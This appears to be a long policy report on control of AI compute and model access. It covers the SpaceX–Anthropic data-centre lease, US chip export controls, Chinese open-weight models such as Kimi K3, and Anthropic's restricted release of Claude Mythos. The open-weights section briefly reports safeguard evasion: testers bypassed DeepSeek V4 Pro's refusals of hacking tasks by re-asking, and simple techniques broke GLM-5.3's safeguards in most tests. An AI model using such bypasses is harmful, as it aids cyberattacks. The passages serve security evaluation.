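Musk's company built Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train Grok. By 2026 the company had more chips than it needed for Grok, and Anthropic didn't have enough to serve its customers. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent the whole data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity. Epoch estimates its computing power at about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

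In February, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts. He was friendlier when the lease was announced, but he wrote on X that SpaceX kept the right to take its chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that the formal announcement did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

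SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in the prospectus for its stock market listing. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months, and either party could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion.

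Musk played down that total on 28 May. CNA reported that he wrote that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. He said the lease was for 180 days, after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX would give Anthropic a reasonable way out, he said, but "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back".

Under the slightly different terms in SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June, either party could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the 180 days seem to have included the notice period. By the date of the prospectus, the lease had grown to about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and its larger successor, Colossus 2.

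By the time Anthropic filed its own prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, the deal had grown much larger. Anthropic would pay up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings.

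| | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Anthropic's prospectus, October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if nobody cancels | about $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end | about November 2026 | April 2027 for one, May or June 2027 for the other |

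Anthropic kept these terms when it amended the prospectus on 10 November. The next day, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts circulated on X, according to which Anthropic would not keep the lease beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. By 17 November nobody had reported a cancellation notice, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

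### What the landlord can do

From January 2027, SpaceX can start to withdraw its chips without giving a reason. It could also threaten to withdraw them unless Anthropic pays a higher rent, much as the mine owner in Hart's example did with coal.

The published terms give SpaceX no say over the model. Anthropic decides what to run on the chips, what values to train into Claude and whom to serve, so SpaceX can't make Claude more favourable to Musk by owning the data centre. SpaceX does have the serious power to reduce how much Claude is available by taking back its chips, but even if it took back all of them, Anthropic would choose which customers and experiments to cut. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre really controls the application of AI, but that is too strong for this case.

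A chip owner could still try to use its control of compute to gain authority over decisions about a model, by making the lease conditional on the model's behaviour. That is why Musk's remark about harming humanity matters. If the contract contains such a condition, someone has to decide what counts as harm, and Musk had called Claude evil three months before SpaceX leased out the chips. Anthropic might then avoid training or releasing something SpaceX would object to, even if SpaceX never invoked the condition.

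A special right to reclaim the chips over harm would add little to SpaceX's ordinary right to end the agreements. After the first months of 2027, SpaceX can end them for any reason, including dislike of the model, with 90 days' notice. A clause about harm would only let it act earlier or without that notice. Speed can matter a great deal. Amazon dropped Parler almost immediately, while 90 days would at least give Anthropic time to move some of its work and warn its customers.

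Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years. He thought the wording of any such provision mattered less than Musk's habit of changing his mind.

### Whether SpaceX needs the rent

SpaceX has a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. In the third quarter of 2026, 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion, came from a single customer it calls Customer B, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic.

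SpaceX has argued that it doesn't depend on the agreements. In June it told the SEC that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers because frontier AI compute was so scarce, or use it for its own models. It had a reason to say so, because it would have had to file the contracts publicly if its business had substantially depended on them. But the claim is plausible. Google, which owns more AI chips than anyone else, has also agreed to rent chips from SpaceX, in a deal that depended on SpaceX delivering 110,000 of them by 30 September, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

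How much Anthropic's rent protects it therefore depends on the market for chips. SpaceX would struggle to find another tenant that can pay $3.1 billion a month if chips are plentiful, but if they are scarce, it could rent its chips to somebody else or train Grok on them. Barnett argued that hosts leave their customers a lot of freedom because they can't use all their servers themselves. That reason would no longer hold if SpaceX needed the compute back, as Musk said on 28 May it might.

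SpaceX is also building quickly, which makes a recall less likely because new chips would give it less reason to take back the older ones it leases out. Musk expected its capacity to grow from 1.7 gigawatts in September to between 2.5 and 3 by the end of the year, and was confident of adding about 10 more in 2027.

SpaceX's two Colossus sites made up only about 3% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, compared with a quarter for Google. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that the SpaceX agreement was the only one in Anthropic's prospectus that either party could end on 90 days' notice. Most of the agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are non-cancellable. A supplier with a small share of the world's chips and an easy exit may have more influence over a customer than one with a large share and a ten-year contract.

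In the terms that CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes, "non-cancellable" mostly means that Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. CNA reports that neither party can cancel the equipment leases involving the chip company Broadcom, except after a default, but it does not report the same for the cloud contracts. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are its suppliers, investors, customers and rivals, could put their own need for compute first.

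Anthropic has tried to reduce the leverage its compute suppliers have over it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the company spent years building software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Anthropic has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the data centres while Anthropic leases the equipment for its own use. It will still rent, but less often from companies that compete with Claude.

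### How much Anthropic could lose

Neither company has published the share of Anthropic's compute that comes from SpaceX, but there are two ways to estimate it.

The first is based on spending. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute. The prospectus doesn't name the seller of the short-term compute, but the amount almost exactly matches what Customer B paid SpaceX. If all of it went to SpaceX, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Its share of the capacity would be smaller, because short-term compute, according to Anthropic, costs significantly more than comparable compute under its long contracts.

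The second is based on power. Colossus 1 draws about 0.3 gigawatts, and the 100,000 or so newer chips that joined the lease by June would draw about 0.2 more. The rent has since risen by a factor of 2.5. If the price per chip stayed the same, Anthropic will be renting about 1.25 gigawatts when SpaceX has delivered everything. If the price per chip rose by 30%, as Epoch thought rental prices had by May, the total will be closer to 1 gigawatt.

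Anthropic's total for 2026 is between 3.5 and 5 gigawatts, so SpaceX's share is between a fifth and a little over a third. The estimate is rough because the newest chips do more work per watt than older ones and the total comes from anonymous sources. Colossus 1, the part that made headlines in May, would alone be less than a tenth of the total.

Losing that much would hurt Anthropic but not stop it. The company would have to ration use, raise prices or postpone experiments, as it did when it ran short in 2025. It aims to double its total capacity in 2027, so losing about 1 gigawatt would set back its planned growth by roughly four months. The timing could be awkward because some of the replacements are uncertain. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or include termination rights. Anthropic expected to pay only about 2% of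 that sum before October 2027, several months after SpaceX could end the lease.

### Does more compute mean better AI?

A company with twice as many chips does not have models that are twice as good, and the relationship between chip count and model quality has weakened.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on how the company's models had improved. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Kaplan credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. His colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

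A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small for a company of Anthropic's size. If its 1.19 million H100-equivalents had all worked on one at 40% of their rated speed, they would have finished in about 30 hours. A company with 100,000 would have needed about two weeks. Organisations that have never made a frontier model have hundreds of thousands of chips, so a lack of compute for the final training run can't be the only thing holding them back.

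The figures discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) include the later stages of training as well as pre-training, which makes them more striking. But one reply noted that "most" allows for exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶. The very best models may still need compute that few companies can spare.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree to limits based partly on pre-training loss. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and lower is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the numbers Kaplan cited in response, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch devised.

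| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four models but ranked third in capability. OpenAI had given o1 and o3 much more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that strengthens whatever earns a model good scores on the tasks it attempts. Three versions of Claude Sonnet showed the same pattern, with almost identical loss but scores that rose from 130 to 140.

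These comparisons show that pre-training is a poor guide to capability. They don't show that compute is unimportant, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives better evidence on how much compute matters, because it separates the effect of extra compute from that of better software. It found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer with half its rival's training compute would match the rival's current model in less than five months.

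The quality of developers' models doesn't closely follow their compute either. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, yet in late October 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model available (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Meta had nearly a million H100-equivalents and was still trying to catch up. Chinese companies, with about a twentieth of the world's compute, were six or seven months behind the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, though the gap would be about twice as long if they couldn't learn from American models.

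However, finding better algorithms also depends on compute, because researchers find them by running experiments, which need chips. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The developer with the most chips can test the most ideas, and others may get the results only when somebody publishes, leaks or copies them.

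Compute also determines how much work a developer can get out of a finished model. If two companies have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies is more powerful. This will matter more as AI takes over AI research, because copies running on the company's chips will then do much of the research. McCandlish expects progress to speed up for this reason even if training runs don't get much bigger.

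The weaker link between training compute and capability makes chips less useful to governments for finding dangerous models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that most of the 2026 Claude models would not have reached. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering such thresholds to 10²⁵. If Epoch's rate of progress continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take less than 10²⁵ in about 16 months.

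## Chinese open-weight models under US chip controls

Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI chips, partly because the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022. Yet Chinese developers publish the strongest models that anyone can download, so access to models has spread even though compute has stayed concentrated.

### What the United States withholds

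The Biden administration restricted chip sales because it worried about Chinese military uses of AI. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for China that stayed within the limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and let them resume three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which stayed off limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department put the change into a rule on 13 January 2026. Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default, but would now judge each application separately, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced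 AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Exporters must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough of the chip.

In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China despite US approvals (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Chinese government, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, may be part of the reason. Its officials had reportedly told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

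Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in July that this was easy and made part of the controls pointless, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop this with a rule that requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries, as Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports. The rule takes effect in mid-February 2027. It may change, because Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping when it came out, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

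Because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad, their success doesn't prove that they managed without American hardware.

### How Chinese developers took the lead in open models

The start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025 and let anyone use and modify it. According to DT Next's *AI Hegemony*, DeepSeek said it had spent far less on chips than OpenAI or Anthropic, and other Chinese companies released dozens of open models in the following months. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites a Stanford analysis for this, which also found that 63% of the new fine-tuned models on the site that month were based on Chinese models. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued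 for closed models, also began publishing weights.

In 2026 the lead passed between several Chinese companies. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April. Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June and later GLM-5.3. Moonshot AI, a start-up with roughly 300 employees, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights later that month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests. Early assessments still ranked it behind both overall.

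These developers trained their models with much less compute than their American rivals. By 20 October no released Chinese model had used more than roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Epoch AI puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at about 5.8 × 10²⁴, an eleventh of its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's capability index, against GPT-5's 150. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, ordinary progress in algorithms over those months would explain only a twofold or threefold difference in compute.

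Distillation may also explain some of the Chinese models' performance, and Anthropic and OpenAI accuse DeepSeek of using it. But Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone couldn't explain Kimi K3's results. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, had also built its own software to get more out of scarce chips.

Dean Ball, who advised the US government on AI before joining OpenAI, was surprised that the Chinese government let companies publish the weights of such models. He attributed this mostly to the government's failure to see the risks, and partly to a shortage of chips for serving customers. On his account, US export controls helped spread Chinese models by making it harder for their developers to sell access. A chip shortage can't be the only reason companies publish weights, because Meta published those of its Llama models while owning an enormous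 number of chips. According to ChinaTalk, publishing also won Chinese companies trust and users around the world, but cost them some revenue.

### What a downloader gains

A hospital that downloads Kimi K3 can run the model on its own machines, so patients' records never go to Moonshot. It can also fine-tune the model on its own documents. Its researchers can examine the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require. Moonshot can't alter or retire the hospital's copy. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists all of these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

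An order like the one in June wouldn't switch off the hospital's copy either. The hospital no longer depends on the model's developer, but if it rents its chips, it still depends on their owner and can lose access to them.

The hospital doesn't get the training data or the code Moonshot used to prepare the data and train the model, so it can't reproduce the model or fully audit how Moonshot made it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, requires code and information about the data before it will call an AI system open source, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). The licence also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users to credit Kimi K3 prominently, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips.

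The hospital also has no right to the next version. Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models but offers others, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. Meta, once the best-known publisher of open weights, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight developers could face funding difficulties as soon as late 2026, and that the effects would show in their models three to nine months later. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the hospital would still have a working copy of Kimi K3, but that copy would fall further behind the best models every month.

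### The hardware Kimi K3 needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured its file at 1.56 terabytes. Most of the weights take up four bits, or half a byte. If all of them did, they would total about 1.4 terabytes. The file is larger because the format also needs scaling factors and some parts of the model use more bits.

Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts. Most of the model consists of separate blocks, called experts, and only a few of them work on any given token, or piece of text. It uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models. This saves a lot of arithmetic but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts.

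Kimi K3's weights alone fill 20 Nvidia H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs more memory for each conversation. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s in four machines, which cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year if they run continuously. The official instructions call for at least one machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving customers, according to the hosting company Northflank.

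A large hospital could afford this, but almost no individual could. People at home have to use smaller models, which are also improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

Serving a model to the public takes far more compute than running it for a company's own staff. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 54,000 times as much compute as Hyperstack's cluster provides. A start-up with 32 chips could download the same Kimi K3 model as a company with OpenAI's fleet, but it would only have enough compute to serve its staff, while the larger company could sell access worldwide.

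Users without enough chips can pay a hosting company to run the model. Chinese developers had 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers, but download counts don't measure who runs the models afterwards. Some hosts are American, including Fireworks, which Epoch used to test Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Together, which it used to test GLM-4.7. Z.ai also sells its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Some users therefore run Chinese models on American companies' hardware, and the hosts earn money from it.

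Users of an open model can change hosts. If a closed model's developer refuses a customer, every cloud that offers the model may have to refuse them too, but any company with enough chips can offer Kimi K3 within the terms of its licence. Competition between hosts gives customers some protection against the hold-up problem that Hart described, though much less protection would remain in a chip shortage, when every host is full.

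### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measured the lag in May 2026 using its capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled results. The earlier model counted as not significantly better if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of these recalculations.

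The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if Epoch had required the open model's main score to be higher. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The lag is longer on tests of hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, including one where a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier on the longer attack. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 had not closed the gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an even longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro across several kinds of ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier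 by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The newest figures come from the engineer Sebastian Raschka. He compares the date a model's weights were published with the date a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the same version of one index. According to HeadTopics' summary of a Gigazine story (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open-weight model on 3 December, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

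| Source | Model and ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day, general ability | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day, general ability | 64 days |

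Raschka's 64 days is the most favorable estimate of the lag because it measures the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest. By 3 December Fable 5.1 had been out for 93 days and Fable 5.2 had a higher score, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was already about three months behind. His release-day figures for other major open models are mostly between two and six months.

All these comparisons may make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best systems to themselves, so public rankings can't include them. A lag of four months may not matter for routine programming, but the same lag means a larger difference in ability if the leading models start to improve faster.

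### Publication can't be undone

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to recall the model, watch for misuse, ban users and repair safeguards, as AISI points out. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals without reversing the training, by asking again a few times.

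A licence gives the developer some legal power over a company it can identify, but almost none over an anonymous criminal with a private copy. Moonshot can therefore expect a large business to credit Kimi K3, but it has no practical way to stop a gang from using the model for extortion. Publishing the weights lets everyone who can run the model decide how to use it, including people nobody would have chosen to trust.

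In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had withheld its own Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of similar cyber abilities. But Epoch, which sells neither model, also got GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for roughly $1,000 each.

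The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Some attackers used cheap open models, while others bought illicitly resold access to closed ones. Closed models therefore don't keep criminals out entirely, but their developers can cut off stolen accounts. The centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

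Openness also helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix their systems before open models catch up.

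The benefit and harm of open weights are hard to compare. Open weights protect people from being cut off by a developer or a government, and that protection is most valuable in an emergency that may never happen. Hacking is already causing harm, though so far much of it seems preventable. The case for publishing is weaker for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because the developer can't recall the weights after discovering the danger.

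### Does open AI leave power with the owners of infrastructure?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that openness does little to reduce concentration of power. They accept that open systems can be more transparent and that people can reuse and extend them. But developing a large model and serving it widely still takes compute, data, labour and software tools, and a few large companies control much of this. Those companies can also profit when outsiders improve their open models and tools for free, and can use claims of openness to argue for lighter regulation. Critics call such claims "openwashing" when they are misleading, and Garrido-Merchán lists openwashing and the shortage of compute as obstacles to collectively run AI.

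Kimi K3 supports much of this argument. Its users need either a costly cluster or a hosting provider, and wider use brings more business to the owners of chips. Its developer, Moonshot, is also a well-funded company that has raised about $2 billion. However, the companies that now publish the strongest open-weight models don't own most of the infrastructure. Moonshot has few chips by American standards, and it gave Amazon's and Google's customers an alternative to the models those companies sell. Publishing the weights therefore left closed developers with less power to decide who can use a good model.

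Advocates of open models can accept that compute is a problem and still want the weights published. Konwinski fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading research only if a handful of companies let them. He points to the internet, where open protocols let people build new products without asking a telephone company. He proposes a research commons, an institution funded by governments, donors and companies that would give outside scientists compute on the scale of a leading developer's. The BigScience collaboration set a modest precedent by training an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer.

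The comparison with the internet is imperfect because an internet protocol costs almost nothing to copy and little to run. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions and concedes that a commons would not match the largest companies' budgets. The commons would also depend on whoever paid for its chips. Both his proposal and the critics' argument imply that publishing weights is not enough without wider access to compute.

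### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls of its own. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. It would ban exporting 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment, but exporters had to start registering their exports immediately.

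The restricted list includes the weights and underlying technology of frontier models. A model would qualify if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. But many more could soon cross it, since Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters.

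China's proposed export controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source work would get automatic licences, which let a company export once it has registered the export, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether this will only add paperwork or give Beijing a new way to control open-source AI. Even if officials approve every release at first, they will know about releases in advance and have a procedure they could later tighten.

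The draft also restricts services less than weights. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces without a licence. Chinese companies that wanted to avoid the licensing rules would therefore have a reason to keep their weights in China and sell access, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

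The Chinese government would have the most control over models with dangerous abilities. The draft rules would prohibit exports of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, unless it is already public. GLM-5.3's weights are already public, so China can't use the new rules to recall them. But if Z.ai builds a model that is much better at hacking, the government could stop the company from publishing its weights.

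## Claude Mythos Preview and a company's choice of who gets access

Moonshot gave up control over who uses Kimi K3 when it published the weights. By contrast, in April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability and shared it with organisations it chose.

### Who Anthropic admitted

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced Claude Mythos Preview and the programme for sharing it. Anthropic said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, so it wanted the organisations behind the world's most important software to fix its flaws first.

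The launch partners were Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and maintainers of open-source programs could apply separately. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

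In its announcement, Anthropic gave only a general criterion, that an organisation's software should matter to a great many people, and didn't explain how it chose among the organisations that met it. Five of the eleven launch partners (Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) also supply Anthropic with chips or computing. Outsiders can't tell how much these business ties influenced the choice, though the overlap isn't evidence of favouritism, since any sensible list would include the makers of Windows and Android.

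On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access.

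Most others, including independent researchers, small security firms and most of the world's hospitals, had to wait to scan their own systems with Mythos Preview, though they benefited whenever a partner fixed software they used.

The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic said the model's safety filters passed requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, it said, Fable 5 was effectively as good as Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing partners. Most people therefore waited two months for the model's general abilities, but a small company that wanted to test its own defences still couldn't use the abilities it needed.

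Anthropic widened access to those abilities in August, partly through other security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic opened a programme that let individuals apply for access too.

### What governments wanted

US officials sought access to Mythos Preview while trying to blacklist Anthropic, the company that made it. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over military use of its models. By 16 April the White House was discussing how to deploy Mythos Preview inside the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that agencies across the government were pressing for access and that the National Security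 Agency was already using the model.

The White House also wanted a say in who else got the model. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reported that the White House opposed a plan to expand access to 120 companies, about 70 more than already had it. Officials were concerned partly because they believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. When chips are short, each new partner can leave less capacity for the others, including government agencies. Anthropic's June expansion was about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed, but it followed several weeks of work with the government.

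The government's role in deciding who got access became formal after the export control order of 12 June. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Some American organisations then regained access. Four days later Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the remaining partners, including the foreign ones. The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, so partners abroad could presumably still use that older model. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

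Other governments had much less influence. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up from earlier models. But a German power company that wanted to use Mythos 5 needed permission from an American company and, from June, from the American government as well. Anthropic held the weights and ran the service throughout these months, while authority over who could use the model shifted towards the American government.

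### Five levels of access

The idea of letting people use a model under controls goes back to Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane pointed out that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

Structured access needs two kinds of control. The first, use controls, limits who can use a model and for what. The second, modification and reproduction controls, stops users from escaping those limits by retraining the model or building their own copy. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved users access over the internet. OpenAI could monitor how they used it and block anyone who, for instance, produced spam. Shevlane also suggested giving different types of users different levels of access, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do.

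| Level | Who can use the model | What they can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Use it before release, often with fewer filters, and retrain it | Mythos Preview before its first partners got it |
| Chosen partners | Organisations the developer picks | Use it for sensitive work while the developer watches | Project Glasswing |
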